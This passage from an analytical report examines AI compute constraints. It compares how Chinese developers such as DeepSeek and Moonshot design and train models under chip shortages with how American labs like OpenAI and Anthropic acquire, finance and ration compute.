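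Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. Denain and Wu assume chips run at 5% to 20% of peak speed during reinforcement learning, so the same number of FLOP takes more chip-hours. A developer could spend much of its chip time on this stage while adding relatively little to its total FLOP.

The formula also leaves out the compute needed to generate synthetic data, which is text that models write for use in training, and counts only the compute needed to learn from it.

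### Designs that save compute or memory

In a mixture-of-experts model, a component called a router chooses which experts process each token. In each layer of V4-Pro, the router chooses six of 384 experts, and one more expert handles every token, so the model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. Using all of them would take about 33 times as much arithmetic. K3's router chooses 16 of 896 experts in a layer.

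Mixture-of-experts models save arithmetic but not memory, because the chips must still store every expert. At four bits per parameter, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about ten Huawei Ascend 950DTs, and processing text requires more. When Chen, Choudhari and colleagues tested K3 for SemiAnalysis, they could not fit it on a single server of Nvidia B200s (*Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*, 2026). These models therefore only partly solve China's chip shortage, since HBM limits Huawei's output more than logic does.

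Spreading the experts over many machines also requires fast links. DeepSeek calculates that each gigabyte per second of link speed can support about 6.1 trillion operations a second in V4-Pro's experts. The Kimi K2.5 technical report, quoted in Lockwood's *Kimi K2.5*, describes H800 clusters whose links between servers work out at 50 gigabytes a second per chip. If all of V4-Pro's expert traffic had to cross such links, they could support only about 307 trillion operations a second per chip, less than a third of an H800's 16-bit peak. Developers therefore try to keep traffic inside a server or have the chips calculate while data is in transit. Moonshot halved the data K3 sends to each expert. Chen and colleagues think this is how Moonshot doubled the number of experts per token without increasing traffic.

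In standard attention, a model compares every token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long takes four times as much work. The model also stores records of all the earlier tokens in memory, in what is called the KV cache. In some of V4-Pro's layers, the model merges the records of every four tokens into one entry and uses only the 1,024 most relevant entries. In others, it merges the records of every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the entries, about 7,800 for a text of a million tokens. At that length, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, and 10% as much memory for the cache.

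Moonshot went further with K3, in which 69 of the 93 layers keep a fixed-size summary instead of a record of every token. The other 24 can still access the whole text, because a summary loses detail. Chen and colleagues explain that the memory saving is smaller in practice than in theory because the software serving K3 stores extra copies of the summary, for example every 32,000 tokens, to reuse earlier work. Memory use therefore still grows with the length of the text.

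Storing numbers in fewer bits also saves memory. DeepSeek trained V4 so that most of its expert weights could be stored in four bits, which takes half the memory of an eight-bit format. This doesn't make the arithmetic any faster on current chips, although DeepSeek thinks future hardware could be a third more efficient. Moonshot also trained K3 to work with four-bit weights.

Together with better data and training methods, such designs have made training much more efficient. V4-Flash took about a quarter less pre-training compute than V3 by the formula. In DeepSeek's own tests, run before later stages of training, it still scored higher than V3.2, an improved version of V3, on 17 of 24 benchmarks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 uses training compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. These figures compare each company's models only with its own older ones, so they cannot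 show whether Chinese developers are more efficient than American ones.

### Whether the shortage led to these designs

Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models, argues that chip scarcity in China probably encouraged many of these methods. Some design choices clearly follow from the hardware. For example, DeepSeek said in its notes on V3.1 that the model's eight-bit number format was intended for the next generation of Chinese chips.

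But American developers use the same methods even though they can buy Nvidia's chips. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model from the American company Arcee AI that uses 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters at a time, or 3.3%, compared with 5.5% for DeepSeek-V3. Arcee also trained it with Muon, the method for updating parameters that DeepSeek used for V4. By the formula, training Trinity Large took 1.3×10²⁴ FLOP, less than half as much as V3. Lower costs are enough reason for a small company to choose such a design, whether or not it can buy chips freely.

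American developers have also borrowed methods from Chinese ones, despite having far more compute. Hugging Face quotes Jerry Tworek, a research lead at OpenAI, as saying that a reinforcement learning method DeepSeek introduced had sped up research at most American labs. Saving compute is useful even when a developer has plenty, because the same chips can then train a better model. An efficiency method that Chinese developers publish therefore does little to close the gap in compute once American developers adopt it.

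Chinese developers have chosen different model designs under the chip shortage. DeepSeek and Moonshot both face export controls, but Moonshot's K3 has more than twice as many active parameters as DeepSeek's V4-Pro. GenAI Assembling contrasts DeepSeek's focus on processing long texts more efficiently with Moonshot's argument that open models had neglected larger-scale pre-training.

Chip scarcity probably influenced how much effort Chinese companies put into efficiency and which bottlenecks they tackled first. The stronger claim that the methods would not exist without export controls is hard to test, because the leading American companies keep their designs secret and may have developed similar methods.

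### Training on Chinese chips

Chinese developers could run models on Chinese chips well before they could rely on those chips for training. In early 2025, the cloud company SiliconFlow was running R1 on Ascends within weeks of the model's release, according to Hugging Face. Later that year, a preview version of V3.2 worked on Ascend and Cambricon chips from the day it came out.

Inference is easier than training to move to new hardware because a fairly small group of chips can run one copy of a model, and a crash interrupts only the answers in progress. In a large training run, one fault can stop thousands of chips, and small arithmetic errors can build up as training continues.

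The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next reasoning model on Huawei's Ascend chips but had not managed a successful run, even with help from Huawei engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascends for inference. ByteDance and Tencent planned to divide training and inference the same way, according to Blablová and Rahman.

Much of the difficulty of using Huawei's chips is in the software. Huawei introduced CANN, its programming tools, in 2019, twelve years after Nvidia introduced its equivalent, CUDA. Blablová and Rahman report that developers often complain of bugs, frequent crashes and poor documentation. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help convert their training code and keep it running. Developers can depend less on either company's tools by using programming languages such as TileLang,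 which can produce code for chips from several makers. DeepSeek used TileLang for many of V4's basic operations.

Few Chinese models had been trained on domestic chips by the end of 2024. Blablová and Rahman found that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released since 2017 were trained on Western hardware. They name iFlytek's Spark 3.5, from January 2024, as the first reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips.

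Huawei's models show that sizeable training runs on Ascends are possible. Huawei says it trained Pangu Ultra, its 135-billion-parameter model from April 2025, on 8,192 Ascends. Pangu Ultra uses all its parameters for every token, so its pre-training took about 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than V4-Pro's. If the chips were 910Bs running at a third of their rated speed, the run would have lasted about four months. But Huawei makes the chips and writes their software, so other developers might need a great deal of help to do the same.

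Other claims about training on Chinese hardware apply to only part of the training or only some of the chips. Baidu used more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun chips for continued pre-training, which starts from an existing model and usually needs much less compute than training a new one. Ant Group trained its Ling model on a mix of Nvidia, Ascend and Cambricon chips.

V4 is the closest DeepSeek has come to training a frontier model on Chinese chips, but it is unclear how much of the training used them. Cunningham notes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Reuters reported the use of Huawei's Ascend chips for some of V4's training, but that Huawei did not specify the stage. The chips could therefore have been used for anything from fine-tuning to part of pre-training, and the report is not evidence that DeepSeek trained the whole model without Nvidia.

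DeepSeek's technical report hints at where Ascends could have helped. The company tested a faster way of running V4's experts on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, and measured speedups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for ordinary inference and up to 1.96 times for work such as generating attempts in reinforcement learning. Generating attempts requires many copies of the model but not one large synchronised cluster, so a developer could do it on Ascends and save its Nvidia chips for pre-training.

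## How American developers ration compute

American AI developers are also short of compute, though they have far more of it than Chinese developers. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, nearly as much as the roughly 2 million in all of China. OpenAI and its main competitors still limit how much customers can use their models.

### How much the largest labs use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American labs use for research, training and inference, on both owned and rented chips.

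| Lab | H100e, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Together the five used about 6.1 million H100e, twice what all Chinese companies could use at home and abroad.

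OpenAI reports that the electrical capacity of its data centres grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this capacity into H100e using the power use of the Nvidia chips it thinks OpenAI rented. The estimate would be up to 30% lower if the 1.9 GW included cooling and other building equipment. It also excludes the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could add about 25%.

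The figures for Google and Meta are less certain because both companies also use AI chips for other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. Google owned about 5 million H100e, but roughly half of its AI compute went to its cloud business.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10% to 15%. The range depends on how long cloud companies take to install chips. If they take three months, chips equal to about 16 million H100 equivalents (H100e) were running at the end of 2025, and OpenAI had 11% of that compute. If they take six months, the total was 12 million and OpenAI had 14%. The five labs' combined share would be 38% with a three-month delay or 51% with a six-month delay, and Epoch AI thinks it was probably under half.

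These figures are now a year old. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started from a lower level, but its compute spending is quadrupling each year while OpenAI's is tripling, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### Experiments, final runs and customers

A lab has to divide its chips between experiments, final training runs and inference for customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it paid for final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI took the total from press reports and calculated the cost of the final runs itself. Subtracting one from the other leaves about $4.5 billion, and nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how the company divided that between experiments,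 synthetic data and models it never released.

OpenAI's R&D compute budget was due to rise to about $9 billion in 2025, but its customers' use of compute grew faster. R&D took more than half of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and roughly half in 2025.

Developers with more compute don't always use more in the final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that OpenAI could have trained GPT-5 with more compute but probably chose not to take the extra time because of market pressure. Developing GPT-5, including experiments, still probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5.

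Newer figures from Anthropic's accounts show that the company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion. Even if that was all compute, it was only 27% of the total, which left at least $6.5 billion for research, training and other uses. Kahn also reports $9.7 billion for R&D computing and infrastructure, but that is more than Anthropic's whole compute expense, so it must include other costs, probably salaries.

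Google expects to use just over half of its AI compute for its cloud business in 2026. That share is not comparable with Anthropic's 27%, because Google's cloud business both serves Gemini models to companies and rents chips to outsiders, including Anthropic.

### What Anthropic pays to get chips quickly

Anthropic published its accounts because it was about to sell shares to the public. It told investors in its prospectus that "the market for compute is intensely competitive" (quoted in Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). An amended version, filed on 2 November 2026, shows the cost of that competition.

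Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the company as saying that $5.0 billion of compute came under short-term commitments and "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. Compute cost 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to the short-term compute and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations.

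Such a premium suggests that chips were scarce, but Anthropic could get them once it was willing to pay. Its compute spending nearly tripled, from about $3.4 billion in the first quarter to $9.86 billion in the third.

Anthropic was short of compute partly because it had ordered too little. Labs sign most contracts long before they know how many customers they will have, and a lab that orders too much still has to pay for the idle chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that the company had planned for tenfold growth and had seen something like 80-fold, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. *The Compute Crunch*, by saanyaojha, reports that OpenAI's chief revenue officer called Anthropic's failure to secure more compute a "strategic misstep" in a leaked memo. OpenAI has an interest in criticizing a competitor, but Amodei himself had said that Anthropic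 was spending somewhat less than some of its competitors.

Anthropic has since committed to far more. The November filing lists about $895 billion of future purchases and leases, mostly for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the total had passed $900 billion eight days later. Only $70.7 billion of this is due in the twelve months after September 2026, and about half is due by the end of 2030. The $70.7 billion is still 1.8 times Anthropic's annualized compute spending in the third quarter.

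Some of this compute may never arrive. About $214 billion of the $895 billion is for deals that a party can still cancel or that depend on a supplier getting finance, buildings or permits. Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, also let either company leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

### Usage limits and dropped products

Most of the documented rationing affects customers. Google limited free access to Gemini 3 after a surge in demand in November 2025, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026). By April 2026, OpenAI had set new daily limits for Plus subscribers, and Anthropic was restricting use on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern. OpenAI also dropped Sora, its video model, partly to free compute for other work.

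Anthropic loosened its usage limits when it got more chips, which is the clearest evidence that a lack of chips caused such limits. On 6 May 2026, it announced that it would rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. The same day, it doubled the five-hour usage limits for Claude Code, its programming tool, and removed the peak-hour restrictions for individual subscribers. It said the new compute had made these changes possible. Epoch AI rates Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100e, so the contract gave Anthropic nearly four times the compute of Huawei's Horinger campus.

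The Pragmatic Engineer also asked whether the shortage had led Anthropic to make Claude Code worse to save compute. The timing fits, but Anthropic did not confirm that it had done this.

Usage limits let companies avoid raising prices. An expert interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* thought companies preferred limits because every customer still gets some access. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who says a lab in Anthropic's position could also delay new customers or buy scarcer compute elsewhere at a higher price.

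There is much less evidence that American labs have delayed models or made them smaller for lack of compute. GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but time pressure seems to explain that better than a shortage of chips. Rationing inside a lab is also harder to see than a usage limit, because customers never learn which experiments researchers had to cancel.

### What limits the American supply

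Chip rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. The largest cloud companies were expected to invest almost $700 billion that year, but Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded that this would not buy enough compute to meet demand.

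High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has limited chip production more than anything else since 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used nearly all of the world's HBM in the second half of 2025. By May 2026, the three main manufacturers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for its EUV machines. HBM is also the main limit on Huawei's best chips, but American designers can buy from all three manufacturers.

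Advanced packaging was the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025, when the same four designers used almost all of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC has since expanded, and by the end of 2025 their share had fallen to between 80% and 85%. Logic wafers were easier to get. The four used only about 11% of the world's most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025, so they could get more by outbidding makers of phones and computers. Epoch AI expects getting more wafers to become harder as Nvidia's Rubin and other new AI chips move to 3nm processes.

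Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out that a site with permits and a large grid connection is worth much more to a lab than empty land. Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack spread 1.43 GW over five sites, mostly with different developers, so they could build at several places at once. For the data centres it leases directly, Anthropic secures the building and power early and orders the chips later, which suggests it expects sites to take longer to get than chips. A teaching model from Stanford treats electricity as the tightest limit, with supply growing by 15% a year. That growth rate is a poor guide to the largest labs because they can take a growing share of the total. OpenAI's capacity, for example, more than tripled in 2025.

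**Finance.** In August 2026, Epoch AI judged that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit. Investors had agreed to lend $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic would lease. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stopped paying. The other $4.5 billion had no such protection and carried 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Anthropic had also raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion in cash in October, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

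OpenAI's finances looked weaker by December. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅, relays reports that the company would use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it had forecast. OpenAI had cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by 6 November. Its revenue had been flat for two months, at an annual rate of about $50 billion. If that continues, a lack of money could limit OpenAI's compute before a shortage of chips does.

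### The same choices with far fewer chips

The table below compares a lab of OpenAI's size at the end of 2025 with a hypothetical lab that has 30,000 H100e. Both use half their compute for R&D, as OpenAI did in 2025, and a tenth of that for final runs, as OpenAI did in 2024. The times assume that chips run as fast as DeepSeek's did when it trained V3.

| | 1.74 million H100e | 30,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
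| Chips for R&D | 870,000 | 15,000 |
| Chips for final runs | 87,000 | 1,500 |
| Time to pre-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4 days | 7.5 months |
| Time for a run the size of Grok 4's | 7 months | 32 years |

If both labs divided their chips the same way, each could complete one run in about seven months, but the larger lab's run would be about 50 times the size. The gap between the biggest Chinese and American runs is therefore about what we would expect if Chinese labs each had tens of thousands of chips and divided them as OpenAI did.

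The smaller lab could train V4-Pro in 11 days if it used every chip, but it would have to stop all its experiments and turn away all its customers during that time. In practice, it has to decide how many chips to take from experiments and customers, and for how long. If the run fails, the lab may not be able to try again. A run the size of Grok 4's would take 19 months even with every chip, so the lab would have to rent more compute or drop the plan.

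A lab with more than a million H100e can train a model like V4-Pro as an experiment. Its hard decisions are how many large experiments to run at once, whether to allocate chips to a product such as Sora, and how tightly to limit customers' usage while new data centres are under construction.

Spending figures suggest that small labs may fall furthest behind in experiments. Denain and Wu found that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million on R&D compute over twelve-month periods in 2024 and 2025, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. Based on the share of this spending that went to final training runs, OpenAI spent 15 to 18 times as much as either company on those runs, but 24 to 41 times as much on the rest of its R&D compute.

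Smaller labs can avoid some of this work through distillation or by learning from the leaders' publications, which should let them spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax's share was more than twice OpenAI's, but Z.ai's was only slightly higher. Three companies are too few to show how much compute a lab saves by following others.

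## What Chinese companies said and spent before November 2026

Most Chinese developers that discuss their limits in public blame a lack of chips. Spending records support this for the large internet companies in 2025. Start-ups were probably short of money too, until investors rushed to fund them in 2026.

### Developers who said they were short of chips

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips, and that money had never been a problem. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model had narrower knowledge of the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. In January 2026, Justin Lin, who led technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that meeting customers' needs took up most of his team's compute,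 while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research on its next models. Lin's remark doesn't show whether Alibaba was unable to buy more chips or chose to put its customers first.

Liang spoke at much greater length in a private online meeting with investors, which OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* dates to 20 May 2026. A transcript leaked in July. According to TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026), Liang said that China trailed the United States mainly in resources, not talent, and that DeepSeek's compute could support only models on the order of ten billion parameters. He must have meant active parameters, and even then the figure is loose, since V4-Pro, released a month before the meeting, has 49 billion. It also can't be a hard technical limit, because a cluster of 10,000 H800s could train a larger model.

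Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, noted that DeepSeek never confirmed the transcript. The newsletter writer Linas thinks it is probably genuine, partly because Liang's rule that hardware should pay for itself in ten months fits the 545% theoretical profit margin on inference that DeepSeek published in 2025. Hardware that lasts five years and pays for itself in ten months earns six times its cost, a profit of 500%. But a forger could have derived the rule from the published margin. DeepSeek's reaction may be better evidence, since Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that the company suspended its second funding round days after the remarks spread.

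A founder raising money has a reason to blame hardware for a gap that investors might otherwise blame on the team. "Resources" could mean either chips or the money to buy them, so the leaked remarks are less useful on this point than the 2024 interview, in which Liang separated the two. That interview was biased too, since a company looks stronger when it says it has plenty of money.

### Companies that said they had enough

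Tencent took the opposite position in 2025. On an earnings call that May, a month after the US stopped unlicensed sales of the H20, its president, Martin Lau, said the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. Shareholders would have wanted to hear that, but it may also have been true, because a company can have enough chips to train the models it already plans and still have too few to expand its cloud business.

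Huawei made a broader claim on 27 August 2025, when Tao Jingwen, the board member in charge of its quality, processes and IT, spoke at a trade event in Guizhou province. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* quotes him as saying that hardware companies led by Huawei "should already be able to largely overcome" the American limits on compute. The event promoted Huawei Cloud, which rents out Ascend chips, and Tao used much of his speech to recommend it.

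Tao also said Huawei had installed more than 238,000 Ascend chips in Guizhou, its largest cloud base, with a total speed of 75.8 EFLOPS, or about 0.32 PFLOPS per chip. If the total is for 16-bit numbers, it equals about 77,000 H100s, or 4% of the compute that OpenAI was using at the end of the year. The figures are plausible for the older Ascend 910B, but they aren't evidence that Huawei had overcome the restrictions for anyone who wanted to train the largest models.

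Tao was mostly talking about ordinary business uses, such as checking contracts and helping factory workers fix machines. Chinese chips may well be good enough for those. Training is harder, and *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with it in June 2026. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* found that six leading Chinese developers still relied on Nvidia while exploring domestic alternatives. Job advertisements are useful evidence here because companies have to list the skills they need in order to hire the right engineers.

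Liang seems to expect this to change. According to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, he told investors that training on domestic chips was a major priority and that Huawei might start delivering training chips in the last quarter of 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the report that DeepSeek had no current plans to train on the Ascends it wants for Inner Mongolia, unless he meant other chips or a later date.

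### How much Chinese and American companies invest

*Examining China's AI Financing*, by the research firm Rhodium Group (September 2026), puts Chinese investment in AI infrastructure in 2026 at 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), double the 2025 figure, against about $800 billion for American data centres. The table compares these figures with other financial measures, using Rhodium Group's exchange rate for yuan.

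| Measure | China | United States | China relative to US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow, 2025 | $25 billion (Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu) | $191 billion (five companies) | 13% |
| Free cash flow, first half of 2026 | −$2 billion (same three) | $14 billion (same five) | – |
| AI infrastructure investment, 2026 | $139 billion | about $800 billion | 17% |
| AI revenue, annual rate, around September 2026 | $11 billion (six developers) | $105 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic) | 10% |

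In 2025 Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had 170 billion yuan of free cash flow, the money left from operations after paying for investments. That equaled more than a third of what Chinese companies invested in AI infrastructure that year, so the three could have bought more chips. By the first half of 2026 the surplus was gone, and Rhodium Group concluded that financing, as well as the shortage of chips, was limiting Chinese investment.

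The three companies' own accounts show a wider gap than the national totals do. Together they invested 208 billion yuan, or $31 billion, in the first half of 2026. The largest American cloud companies were on course to invest almost $700 billion over the full year, so the three Chinese companies were investing at about a tenth of the American rate. The comparison leaves out ByteDance, whose upgraded plans account for more of China's growth in 2026 than any other company's.

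American companies also found it easier to keep spending once their cash ran low. The five in the table raised a net $163 billion of debt in the first half of 2026, up from $90 billion in all of 2025. Chinese AI companies rely on bank loans and share sales and have not yet turned to the bond market. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) calls the American advantage in capital "overwhelming".

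### What Tencent did when it could get chips

Tencent's accounts are more useful than investment totals for distinguishing a shortage of chips from a shortage of money. Its capital spending fell during 2025, which Rhodium Group attributes to difficulty obtaining AI chips. Alibaba, which designs its own chips and has more access to data centres abroad, did not have the same trouble. Both were rich companies in the same economy, so a general shortage of money would not explain the difference well.

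Supply then improved. SMIC made more chips for Chinese designers in 2026, H200s began to arrive in August, and Chinese companies were using chips in third countries. Tencent's capital spending in the third quarter reached 81.4 billion yuan, up from 13.0 billion a year earlier, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026). Analysts had expected 55.4 billion. Revenue rose only 8% over the same year, so capital spending went from about 7% of revenue to 39%.

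A company short of money or customers would probably not have done this. Tencent's spending is therefore the best evidence from the companies' accounts that chips were the limit in 2025, and it casts doubt on the reassurance Lau had given investors. But Tencent is only one company, and factors other than chip supply could also have affected its spending. The total includes buildings, land and office campuses as well as chips, and 郑 (2026) reported in *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力* that Tencent's managers described equipment prices as high. Tencent may also have become more worried about falling behind.

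In the second quarter, Tencent made about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments, almost as much as its 59 billion yuan of capital spending. Buyers generally pay in advance when sellers can choose among customers, so the prepayments also suggest scarcity. Telecompaper's *Tencent Q3 revenues rise 8%* reported that AI spending had pushed free cash flow below zero. On a call on 18 November, managers said they expected cash spending to stay near its peak through 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*. Money could therefore limit Tencent in a way it did not in 2025.

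### Why Chinese developers earn so little

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI developers have about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. *国内"AI六小龙"营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* (张) lists the annual revenue of each: about $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba, $1.8 billion for Zhipu (also called Z.ai), $1 billion each for Moonshot and DeepSeek, and $0.8 billion for MiniMax. Anthropic's is about $65 billion and OpenAI's is $40 billion.

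These are annual rates based on recent months, and some are uncertain, especially DeepSeek's. The Information's *Deepseek* reports that the company's revenue was about $71 million in the first seven months of 2026, or $121 million at an annual rate. Sales were growing very fast, but they would have had to reach about eight times that average to hit an annual rate of $1 billion. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of access to models and leave out extra advertising or shopping revenue that AI may bring in. Rhodium Group's total for seven developers, $10.7 billion, is nearly the same as Epoch AI's for six, but this is weak confirmation because the two give identical figures for ByteDance and Alibaba.

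Chinese AI companies have low revenue despite having many users, because each paying user spends less. ByteDance's Doubao app has about 380 million monthly users, Alibaba's Tongyi 170 million and DeepSeek 130 million. Chinese users are also not unusually reluctant to pay. About 6% of the users of MiniMax's apps paid in the first nine months of 2025, compared with about 5% of ChatGPT's users that year. But a standard plan for MiniMax's video generator costs as little as 55 yuan ($8), compared with $20 for ChatGPT Plus.

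Chinese developers also give up revenue by publishing their models' weights, because any cloud company can then sell access to the same model. On 26 August 2026 Zhipu released the weights of GLM 5.3 Flash and put the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Twelve other companies were offering it a day later, and 26 were by mid-September, eight of them at lower prices. Zhipu's share of the model's use on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days, while the model's total use there rose 17%. Moonshot has tried to recover some of the revenue it loses this way through K3's licence, which requires large sellers to sign a commercial agreement.

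DeepSeek also keeps its revenue down, in a different way, by using much of its compute for training. According to 张, training takes more than 70% of its compute, compared with roughly half for research and training at OpenAI in 2025. DeepSeek earns an estimated gross margin of 70% to 80% on selling access to V4, so it could probably make more money by using some of its training chips to serve customers instead. Its revenue therefore understates the demand for its models.

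Lack of revenue doesn't seem to have held back Chinese investment as much as one might expect. China's AI infrastructure spending is about 13 times the revenue of its six leading developers, while American spending is about 8 times the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. These ratios are rough because much of the infrastructure in both countries serves other companies. But if weak demand were the main constraint, Chinese companies would probably invest less per dollar of AI revenue than American ones.

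### Prices and usage

Chinese developers have cut their prices by more than 90% since 2023, according to 虎嗅网's *国内大模型行业三类玩家格局初定，五条商业化路径与盈利三关显现* (2026). One would not expect such cuts from companies with too little compute to serve their customers. But DeepSeek did run out of capacity at times. In February 2025, after its R1 model suddenly became popular, it stopped accepting payments for new API credit, citing a shortage of server capacity.

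Zhipu's API prices rose 101% in the first half of 2026, while its customers used about 40 times as many tokens. Usage normally falls when prices double, so demand must have grown a great deal. To serve that many tokens, Zhipu must have gotten much more compute or used it far more efficiently. It also wanted more customers on its own machines and was moving toward selling access online. Installing models on customers' servers brought in 73.7% of its revenue in 2025 but only 13.5% in the first half of 2026.

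Zhipu's gross margin on API sales was about 18.9% in 2025, so each 100 yuan of sales cost it about 81 yuan. If prices had doubled and the cost per token had stayed the same, the margin would have risen to about 60%. It rose to only 24.6%, which implies that each token cost nearly 90% more to produce. More expensive compute could explain the increase, as could larger models, which need more arithmetic per token. Zhipu's accounts don't separate the two.

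Other developers were also reportedly raising prices by August. *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026) describes this as an attempt to earn a better return on growing investments, a motive that would lead to higher prices even if chips were plentiful. Chip prices are stronger evidence of a shortage. The price of the Ascend 950PR rose about 20%, and the price of smuggled H200 servers tripled over a year, which means that buyers had money and were competing for a limited supply.

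### What the start-ups' money could buy

The start-ups had far less money than Tencent in 2025. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised about 9 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) from private investors that year, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu and MiniMax combined. Even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips, neither company could have afforded anything close to Anthropic's compute. DeepSeek was an exception because Liang could fund it himself. He is now richer than either Dario Amodei or Sam Altman, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*.

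Then the four raised 179 billion yuan, or about $27 billion, in the first eight months of 2026. Rhodium Group puts Moonshot's value at 50 times its annual revenue and Zhipu's at 46 times, compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 21 times for Anthropic in the United States. These valuations suggest that Chinese start-ups were not having trouble raising money, though the boom could end quickly if share prices fell.

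DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) in its first outside funding round, 40% of it from Liang, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. At the $20,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes for the Ascend 950DT, that would buy every 950DT Huawei is expected to make in 2026 and leave more than $1 billion. The four start-ups together raised more than twice what Huawei expected to earn from all its AI chips that year. They also need money for staff, buildings and electricity, and they rent much of their compute. But they had enough money for chip supply to become a serious limit, which was much less clear for most of them in 2025.

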